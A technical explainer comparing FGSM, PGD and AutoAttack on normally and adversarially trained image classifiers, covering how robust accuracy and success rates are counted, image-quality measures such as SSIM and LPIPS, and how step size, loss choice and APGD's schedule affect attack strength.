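# FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack on normally and adversarially trained image classifiers: success rates and image quality

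## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier that labeled the original correctly mislabels the changed version. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat "dog" after each pixel is made slightly lighter or darker. Researchers produce these images with algorithms called attacks, which they use mostly to measure robustness. The fewer images an attack can get misclassified, the more robust the classifier is. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. AutoAttack runs four stronger attacks in sequence and counts as successful on an image if any of them succeeds.

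This report compares how often each attack succeeds and how much it damages the image. Both comparisons need care because papers calculate success rates over different sets of images, and the common measures of damage give conflicting results.

### Images, logits and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide the values by 255, so that an image becomes a point $x$ in $[0,1]^d$, with $d = 3072$ for CIFAR-10.

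The classifier turns $x$ into one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and its prediction is the class with the highest logit. To turn logits into probabilities it computes $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual measure of how wrong the network is about an image of correct class $c$ is the cross-entropy loss, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write as

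$$\mathrm{CE}(x,c) = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

The loss is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. A gradient-based attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. For that it needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value:

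$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,c) = (p_c - 1)\,\nabla_x z_c + \sum_{i \neq c} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

The coefficient $p_c - 1$ is negative, so a small move along the gradient tends to lower the correct logit, while the sum tends to raise the other logits, each in proportion to the probability its class already has. In practice the runner-up class gets most of the push. (If $p_c$ is almost exactly 1, every coefficient is almost 0 and the gradient is nearly useless, which is one way PGD can fail.)

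FGSM and PGD need white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network and its weights, to compute this gradient. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs. For example, Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, tries random changes and keeps those that improve its objective. Evaluators normally assume a white-box attacker because they want to measure the network's worst-case performance.

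### The threat model

Without a limit on the change, the exercise would be trivial: anyone can replace the cat with a dog. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. In Croce and Hein's formulation, the attack starts from an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly as $c$, and a changed image $x'$ counts as adversarial if

$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq c, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

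The budget ε limits the size of the change, and the subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure it. Under the L∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value; under the L2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The last condition keeps $x'$ a valid image, with every colour value between black and white.

The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value may move by up to eight of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it is 4/255. Budgets under different norms aren't directly comparable. The common L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, but moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74.

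RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers with a library of downloadable models, also uses these budgets. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described it in *RobustBench* in 2021, it held more than 120 evaluations, with AutoAttack as the standard test. They exclude classifiers whose gradients with respect to the image are zero, classifiers with a random component, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, on the grounds that such designs often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness. The leaderboard therefore mostly covers networks on which a standard attack has a fair chance of working.

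Croce and colleagues took their budgets from the literature, where the limits were intended to be small enough to keep the true label the same. That is an assumption about what people see, and the mathematical threat model does not enforce it.

The networks under attack were trained either normally or adversarially. Normal training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on unmodified images only. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 and reached a test accuracy of 87%.

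Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Madry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on images that a seven-step PGD attack had changed within a budget of 8/255. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) used this network as one of its targets.

### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it classifies correctly both before and after the attack. An image misclassified before the attack therefore counts against robust accuracy, even if some change to it would produce the right answer.

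A published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Each adversarial example found proves that the network fails on that image, but a better search might find more. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out, and certified lower bounds are often far below it. The published figure therefore depends on both the network and the attack. For example, Madry and colleagues measured 47.04% for their network, and AutoAttack reduced that to 44.04%.

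Papers on attacks tend to report a success rate instead, and here the denominator matters. Write $A$ for clean accuracy and $R$ for robust accuracy. Over all test images, the error rate under attack is $1 - R$. Over the images that the network first got right, the attack's success rate is

$$\frac{A - R}{A} = 1 - \frac{R}{A}.$$

The Madry network has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so it misclassifies 1,286 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images without any attack. AutoAttack causes it to misclassify 4,310 of the remaining 8,714, a success rate of 49.5%, and the network still classifies the other 4,404 correctly. The total under attack is 5,596 errors, or 55.96% of all images, but this overstates AutoAttack's success rate because it includes the 1,286 images the network already got wrong.

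The gap between the two figures is $R(1-A)/A$. It disappears when an attack succeeds on every image, so the distinction hardly matters for normally trained networks under PGD. Adversarially trained networks keep a good deal of robust accuracy and often have lower clean accuracy, so their gap can be large. The first three columns of numbers below follow directly from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results, and the last comes from the formula above.

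| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Errors over all images | Success rate on images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 55.96% | 49.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80.89% | 43.48% | 56.52% | 46.2% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 56.5% |

On ImageNet the two ways of counting differ by almost 16 percentage points. In the CIFAR-10 rows they rank the networks in opposite orders. The Madry network makes fewer errors overall, but AutoAttack breaks a larger share of the images that the network first classified correctly. Both counts are valid, and choosing between them doesn't change how attacks on the same network rank, because $A$ is fixed and the attack that leaves the lower robust accuracy is stronger by either count.

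Lorenz and colleagues don't make clear whether an image that was misclassified before the attack counts as a success. They divide the number of successfully perturbed images by the number of "all samples" and describe the result as robust accuracy from the attacker's side.

### What "valid" means

A success rate measures how often an attack changes the classifier's prediction, not whether the changed images are valid. Papers on these attacks use "valid" in several senses.

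In the weakest sense, an adversarial image is valid if it stays within the budget and the pixel range. PGD images always meet this condition because each step ends by returning the image to the allowed region. Validity can also mean that the image turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. It can also be defined by a threshold on a similarity score. Hameed and György judged by eye that a value of about 0.7 on the structural similarity index (SSIM, defined below) is enough for the class of a CIFAR-10 image to remain recognisable, and they used that value to screen out ruined images. Most readers probably take validity to mean that people still see the original class.

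These tests come apart in practice. Hameed and György show a handwritten "3" after two different attacks, with nearly the same distance from the original under the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), the L2 norm and the L∞ norm. One version is close to unrecognisable, with an SSIM of 0.39. The other is still easy to read, but its SSIM is 0.58, so a cut-off of 0.7 would throw out an image that any person could label. (The cut-off came from colour photographs, where SSIM values run higher, which is itself a reason not to carry it from one dataset to another.)

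An attack can also change an image's true class while staying within the budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify AutoAttack images that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 model. They estimate that human performance levels off near 90%, and they attribute this to the attack producing images that no longer match their original labels. The study was small, but it suggests that the assumption behind the standard budgets holds for most images but not all.

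Below, an *adversarial example* is an image that stays within the budget and the pixel range and turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. It is *valid* only if people still see the original class in it. A high similarity score is some evidence of validity but isn't part of the definition. The change can be visible, as long as a cat covered in obvious speckle, for example, is still recognizable as a cat. Hameed and György mention invisibility separately, as a stricter requirement. A success rate therefore gives only an upper bound on the number of valid adversarial examples, and finding the actual number requires asking people what they see.

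### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

The oldest of the three common measures of image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It starts from the mean squared error between the two images and puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - x'_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $L$ is the range of the pixel values (1 for images in $[0,1]$, 255 for raw files). Higher means closer. Since the mean squared error is just the squared L2 distance divided by $d$, PSNR is the L2 norm in other units. If every value moves by exactly 8/255, it comes to 30.1 dB, and no attack that keeps to that budget can score lower.

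PSNR doesn't depend on where the errors fall or what pattern they make. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004), the paper that introduced SSIM, demonstrates this with a picture of a boat degraded in several ways, each tuned to a mean squared error of 210 on the 0–255 scale, or about 24.9 dB. The version with stretched contrast looks fine and the blurred one looks bad, but they have the same PSNR.

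SSIM compares small regions of the two images by brightness, contrast and structure. With the standard parameter choices, the product of these comparisons simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean pixel value in the region, $\sigma^2$ the variance, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance between the two versions. The constants $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$ keep the denominator away from zero in dark or flat regions. Wang and colleagues slide an 11 × 11 window across the image and average the results. Identical images score 1. On the boat, the contrast-stretched version scores 0.92 and the blurred one 0.71, which is much closer to how the images look.

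SSIM also has limitations. Wang and colleagues computed it on brightness alone in their main test, so it did not measure colour differences, though later users such as Hameed and György average it over the colour channels. Its designers did not intend it for geometric distortion, where the content shifts or warps, but this hardly matters here because FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack alter pixel values in place.

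The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) hands the comparison to a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, define it as

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}\right)\right\|_2^2.$$

Both images go through a pretrained network. At each position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, the formula rescales the network's activations for each image to unit length ($\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$) and subtracts one from the other. It then multiplies each channel by a weight from $w_l$, squares and sums the results, averages over positions and adds up the layers. A lower total means the two images are closer. To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64 × 64 patch with two distorted versions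 and asked which version was nearer to the original.

On that task, human judges agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Off-the-shelf network features, with no weights fitted, agreed with them 67% to 69% of the time, against 63.2% for L2 distance and 63.1% for SSIM. SSIM therefore did no better than the pixel error it was meant to improve on, although it had clearly beaten PSNR in Wang and colleagues' test on 344 compressed photographs. The mix of distortions probably explains the difference, since Zhang and colleagues included shifts and warps as well as noise, blur and compression. They did not include adversarial noise, so it is unclear how well LPIPS matches human judgment on attacked images. The small patches also steer LPIPS towards measuring low-level similarity rather than whether the image still shows the same object.

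Adversarial noise may also distort LPIPS scores, because LPIPS runs on a neural network and the noise is designed to disturb neural networks. The German organisation appliedAI tested this with PGD images made against a network of the VGG family, at a budget of 0.05. As a control, it added the noise made for one image to a different image. The distortion looks much the same but rarely fools the classifier (7.2% errors instead of 99%). When LPIPS ran on a VGG network, the true adversarial images scored as further from their originals than the controls did. When it ran on AlexNet, an older and different design, the gap almost disappeared: the distance between the two distributions of scores fell from 0.181 to 0.005.

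appliedAI concludes that comparing attacks still takes human surveys, largely because another family of attacks, which move brightness around within the image, did shift the AlexNet-based scores. For PGD under the L∞ norm its results are milder. They suggest that LPIPS is usable if it runs on a different kind of network from the one under attack, and an LPIPS figure that comes without the name of its network is hard to interpret.

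## How do FGSM and PGD change an image?

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and changes every colour value by the full budget ε. PGD changes the image in smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one.

### FGSM: the best step if the loss were linear

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as linear near the image. Write $J(x)$ for the loss at image $x$, $g$ for its gradient there, and $\eta$ for the change. Then

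$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\eta_i, \qquad |\eta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

Under the L∞ limit, each $\eta_i$ can take any value between −ε and ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where the slope $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\eta_i = \varepsilon$; where it is negative, the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Either way the term adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$, which gives

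$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

Only the sign of each slope matters. A colour value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, because moving it uses up no budget that another value could have used. (Under an L2 limit the values share one budget, and the best linear change is $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which moves the influential values further.)

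The same calculation shows why such small changes can matter so much. If a classifier computes a linear score $w^\top x$ from $n$ colour values, moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. This equals $\varepsilon n \bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight, so the effect on the score grows with the number of values even though no value changes by more than ε.

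Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the score rises by about 0.96. On a 224 × 224 colour image, with 150,528 values, it rises by about 47. Random noise has nothing like this effect. If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel, and the CIFAR-10 score typically changes by about 0.017, some 55 times less than under FGSM. (The proportional growth does depend on the average weight staying the same size as $n$ increases. If weights shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the effect grows only as $\sqrt{n}$.)

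For logistic regression, where the loss depends on a single linear score, FGSM finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are nearly linear. Designers choose near-linear components because they make networks easier to train. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation of adversarial examples as "generally accepted".

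*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and apply a different linear function in each. In the paper's experiments, an image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the network was more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. These results rule out the strict version of the linear explanation, and they mean that the slope at the original image may not hold for the whole step. FGSM can still work, because a function made of many short linear pieces can be nearly straight overall.

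De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that FGSM images lie at a corner of the allowed box. Each colour value changes by exactly ε, unless its slope was zero or the change was cut short by the limits of the pixel range. Clipping FGSM images to that range was optional in the attack library CleverHans, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Without clipping, a value of 250 on the 0–255 scale can become 258, which an 8-bit image file cannot store.

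### When one step overshoots

Let the margin be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the classifier is right while the margin is positive. Suppose that as the image moves a distance $t$ in the FGSM direction, the margin follows

$$m(t) = 0.1 - t + 1.2t^2,$$

and that the budget is ε = 1. At the original image the margin is 0.1 and its slope is −1. A straight line with that slope would bring the margin down to −0.9 at $t = 1$. The real curve bends back up, and FGSM lands at $m(1) = 0.1 - 1 + 1.2 = 0.3$. The classifier is still right, and by a wider margin than before the attack.

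FGSM steps past the adversarial examples, which lie between about $t = 0.12$ and $t = 0.72$. A PGD step of 0.25 from the same starting point gives $m(0.25) = 0.1 - 0.25 + 0.075 = -0.075$, so the classifier misclassifies the image.

FGSM with a budget of 0.25 would have succeeded too. Its success rate can therefore fall as the budget grows. This could never happen with a perfect search, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier with FGSM, and the classifier's accuracy stayed roughly level as they raised ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Overshooting may be part of the reason.

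### PGD step by step

A full PGD attack under the L∞ norm works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each colour value of the original image, and clip the result to the pixel range.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the image back onto the ε-box: if a value is now more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest value that isn't.
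5. Clip every value to the pixel range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then check the predicted class.
7. If the classifier is still right, start again from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any run does.

With $g^t$ for the gradient at the current image $x^t$, steps 3 to 5 come down to one formula for each colour value:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \min\left\{1,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\left\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; x_i^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i^t)\right\}\right\}.$$

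For example, a value of 250 on the 0–255 scale with a budget of 8 may end up anywhere from 242 to 255. If it currently stands at 254 and the next step would add 2, PGD sets it to 255. (The attack climbs the loss despite being called gradient descent; the name fits if one thinks of it as descending the negative loss.)

Most of PGD was already in the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues. They moved each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, clipped it to the box and the pixel range, and repeated this $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\, 1.25\varepsilon)$ times, or 10 times for a budget of 8. But they always started from the original image, so every run followed the same path and restarting would have gained nothing.

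*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) added the random start to PGD, which made restarts useful. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) accordingly cites Kurakin and colleagues for PGD itself and describes the 2017 method as PGD with a random initialisation.

Mądry and colleagues changed the algorithm only slightly, and their larger contribution was evidence that PGD is hard to beat. They took five images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. For any one image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. In related measurements, the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, so the loss seems to have many separate peaks of similar height. From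 this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks.

They also found adversarial changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image. FGSM can never produce these because its step always follows the gradient's signs. When the budget is small, though, they found that the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to produce similar images.

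The conjecture has held up fairly well for Mądry and colleagues' networks. Croce and Hein later reached higher losses on them with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, but this made the networks misclassify only slightly more CIFAR-10 images. The conjecture is also about how high the loss gets, and two runs with nearly the same loss can differ in whether the network misclassifies the image.

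### What the settings change

On the curve $m(t) = 0.1 - t + 1.2t^2$, the result also depends heavily on the step size. The runs below start at the original image, without a random start, and each step goes in the direction that lowers the margin.

| Step size | Positions visited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | The classifier is right every time |
| 0.7 | 0.7, 0, 0.7, 0, … | Wrong after odd-numbered steps only |
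| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, … | Wrong from the first step on |
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, … | Wrong from the twelfth step on |

With a step size of 1, PGD fails in the same way as FGSM, however many steps it takes. A random start can fix this. For example, the same step from $t = -0.5$ leads to $t = 0.5$, where the margin is −0.1. With a step size of 0.01, a ten-step attack stops too early. With a step size of 0.7, a seven-step run ends on a misclassified image, but a 20-step run ends back at the original image, so it counts as a success only if the evaluator checks every image along the way. Even the run with steps of 0.25 never reaches the lowest margin, at about $t = 0.42$, because its step size never shrinks.

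On real networks, the effect of step size ranges from negligible to very large. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts on networks trained to resist attacks, changing only the step size and the loss. The robust accuracies below are for three CIFAR-10 networks, trained by Mądry and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Pang and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Cross-entropy, step ε/10 | Cross-entropy, step ε/4 | Cross-entropy, step 2ε | CW loss, step ε/4 |
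|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 45.82% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 55.30% |
| Pang and colleagues | 56.02% | 56.04% | 56.22% | 44.41% |

A step of 2ε is as wide as the box, so it moves each colour value with a nonzero gradient straight to an edge. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search. Steps this large work slightly worse than small ones on Mądry and colleagues' network but almost ten points better on Zhang and Wang's, where the gradients are probably a poor guide for small steps.

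The last column replaces cross-entropy with the CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,c) = -z_c + \max_{i \neq c} z_i.$$

This loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. A row labelled "CW" in a table of PGD results usually refers to PGD with this loss, not the separate Carlini-Wagner attack that looks for the smallest change.

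Switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss lowers the measured robust accuracy of Pang and colleagues' network by more than 11 points, but cross-entropy does slightly better on Mądry and colleagues' network. One reason cross-entropy can fail is that the computer may round very small gradients to zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one, but a gradient of zero leaves the colour value unchanged. AutoAttack includes the DLR loss partly to avoid this problem.

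More steps make PGD stronger, but only up to a point. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network using a PGD step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with 20. Croce and Hein ran up to 1,000 steps on several networks and found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations, except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results. They therefore call it misleading to judge an attack's strength by its number of iterations.

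Restarts can matter more than extra steps. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01, the results were:

| Steps per run | One run | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Forty steps of 0.01 can move a colour value by at most 0.4, but the allowed range is 0.6 wide. A value that starts near one edge therefore can't reach the other in 40 steps, which may explain part of the gain from using 100.

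"PGD-20" therefore identifies an attack only loosely. The name normally gives the number of steps but not the step size, the starting point, the number of restarts or the loss. Two papers can both report PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 but have run attacks of quite different strength. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps on Zhang and Wang's network and measured anything from 67.38% to 48.59%, depending only on the step size and which of these two losses they used.

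### The cost in forward and backward passes

FGSM takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Checking whether the attack worked takes another forward pass. PGD repeats both passes at every step, so $R$ runs of $N$ steps take $N \times R$ of each. A single 20-step run takes 20 times as much computation as FGSM. The strongest MNIST attack above, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, takes about 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes per image, though an evaluator can avoid some of these by dropping each image once a run succeeds on it.

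PGD's extra computation is usually manageable when testing a finished network, but adversarial training repeats it at every weight update. Normal training needs one forward and backward pass per update. Seven-step PGD adds seven more, so each update takes about eight times as much computation. FGSM only doubles the computation, which is why researchers keep trying to train with it despite the risk of catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist FGSM but not PGD.

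These efforts have produced several variants of FGSM, and De Palma and colleagues describe two of them. RS-FGSM starts from a random point in the ε-box, takes a step of 1.25ε and projects the result back onto the box. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, about 62.5% of the colour values end up at the edge of the box. N-FGSM typically starts from a random point in a box twice as wide, takes a step of ε and skips the projection, so a colour value can change by up to 3ε. These images can be useful for training, but many exceed the budget and wouldn't count as adversarial examples in a test.

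## What does AutoAttack add to PGD?

A poor choice of PGD settings can make a weak network look robust, so Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each new network.

The AutoAttack paper identifies several weaknesses in standard PGD. The step size is fixed, and the attack doesn't adjust for how many iterations remain or whether the loss is still rising. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the scale of the logits, even though that scale doesn't affect which class the network picks.

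AutoAttack replaces PGD with Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically, and runs it with two losses. It also adds FAB and Square Attack, which work differently and can succeed where APGD fails.

### APGD: a step size that responds to progress

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ε-box, and can only reduce it from there. Large early steps explore the box, and small later steps climb towards a nearby peak of the loss. With η for the current step size, $g^k$ for the gradient and $P$ for the projection onto the ε-box and the pixel range, each iteration computes

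$$z^{k+1} = P\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g^k)\right),$$
$$x^{k+1} = P\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right).$$

The point $z^{k+1}$ is where ordinary PGD would go next. APGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. This second term, called momentum, damps sudden reversals while the steps are large.

APGD reviews its step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of $N$ iterations, the first checkpoint comes after $0.22N$ iterations. The gap between checkpoints then shrinks by $0.03N$ each time, to a minimum of $0.06N$. APGD rounds each checkpoint up to a whole iteration.

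With 100 iterations, the gaps between checkpoints are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD kept the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since.

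The second condition detects runs that keep moving without improving the loss overall. For example, three small gains followed by one large drop meet the 75% requirement but can leave the loss no higher than before. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Eight halvings would reduce the step to ε/128, which for a budget of 8/255 means from 16 to 1/16 on the 0–255 scale.

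The curve $m(t) = 0.1 - t + 1.2t^2$ from the discussion of PGD shows how these rules work together. With a budget of 1 and a step size of 2, ordinary PGD moves from the original image to $t = 1$ and then alternates forever between $-1$ and 1, both of which the classifier gets right.

APGD goes to 1, then $-0.25$, then 0.375, where the margin is about $-0.11$ and the classifier is wrong. It then enters its own loop, in which only about one step in three raises the loss, so at the first checkpoint it halves the step size and returns to 0.375. This is close to 0.42, where the margin is lowest.

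Because the checkpoints scale with $N$, APGD explores for longer when it has more iterations. Croce and Hein ran it for between 25 and 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained networks. With more iterations, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Suppose a network with four classes gives an image the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.15. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives (50, 30, 10, 0), which leaves the prediction unchanged but reduces the loss to about 2 billionths.

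The gradient also shrinks. Single-precision arithmetic now rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, so that class's term in the gradient becomes zero. If the logits were instead 100 times their original size, the runner-up's probability would be about $10^{-87}$, which single precision rounds to zero, so every term of the gradient would be zero.

Croce and Hein found this problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD had very little success. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective without changing any of the network's predictions.

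Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,c) = -\frac{z_c - \max_{i\neq c} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit, $z_{\pi_2}$ the second highest, and so on. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) it equals $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. For (50, 30, 10, 0) it is $-20/40$, which is again $-0.5$. Adding a constant to every logit makes no difference either, because the constant cancels in both differences.

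The numerator is the margin, so, like the CW loss, DLR is positive only when the classifier is wrong. For a correctly classified image it lies between $-1$ and 0. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because with the second-highest, the ratio would equal $-1$ for every correctly classified image and the gradient would be zero. Using the third-highest also favours images where the runner-up is close to the correct class and well ahead of the rest.

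A targeted attack pushes the image towards one particular wrong class $t$. For this, Croce and Hein use

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,c) = -\frac{z_c - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

In the example, the targeted loss is about $-0.44$ for the runner-up and $-0.89$ for the third class. Averaging the third and fourth logits keeps the loss from being constant when the target itself ranks third. (The formulas need at least three and four classes respectively, so neither works for a two-class network.)

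To separate the effect of the step-size rule from that of the loss, Croce and Hein ran PGD and APGD with each loss on 43 networks designed to resist L∞ attacks. They tried PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum. The version with momentum and a step size of ε/4 was most often the strongest. Mean robust accuracy over the 43 networks was:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
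|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

APGD lowers the average by between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowers it by 5.5 points, so on average the loss matters more than the step-size rule. PGD users could do better than these averages by picking the best of the six PGD versions for each network, but APGD still beat that best version on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. On most of the exceptions, such as Zhang and Wang's network, PGD did best with a step size of 2ε.

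On average, DLR is only slightly more effective than the CW loss, and its main benefit is that it fails less badly. On individual networks, the CW loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and at most 5 points lower.

### FAB: looking for the smallest change

PGD and APGD try to raise the loss with a change of any size within the budget, while the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that causes an error. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which uses the decision boundary to find this change. The decision boundary is the surface where the network's prediction changes from one class to another.

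FAB estimates how far away that boundary is by treating the logits as linear near the current image. Under the L∞ norm, and leaving aside the limits of the pixel range, the estimated distance to the boundary with wrong class $l$ is

$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_c|}{\|\nabla z_l - \nabla z_c\|_1}.$$

This is the FGSM calculation in reverse. FGSM fixes the budget and maximises the linear gain, while FAB works out the budget at which the linear gain would just close the gap between two logits. Each iteration then goes as follows:

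1. Choose the wrong class with the smallest estimated distance.
2. Find the point on its linear boundary nearest to the current image, and the point on it nearest to the original image. Both must lie in the pixel range.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, with a slight overshoot to help cross the real boundary.
4. If the network misclassifies the result, save it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. Then move a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue from there.

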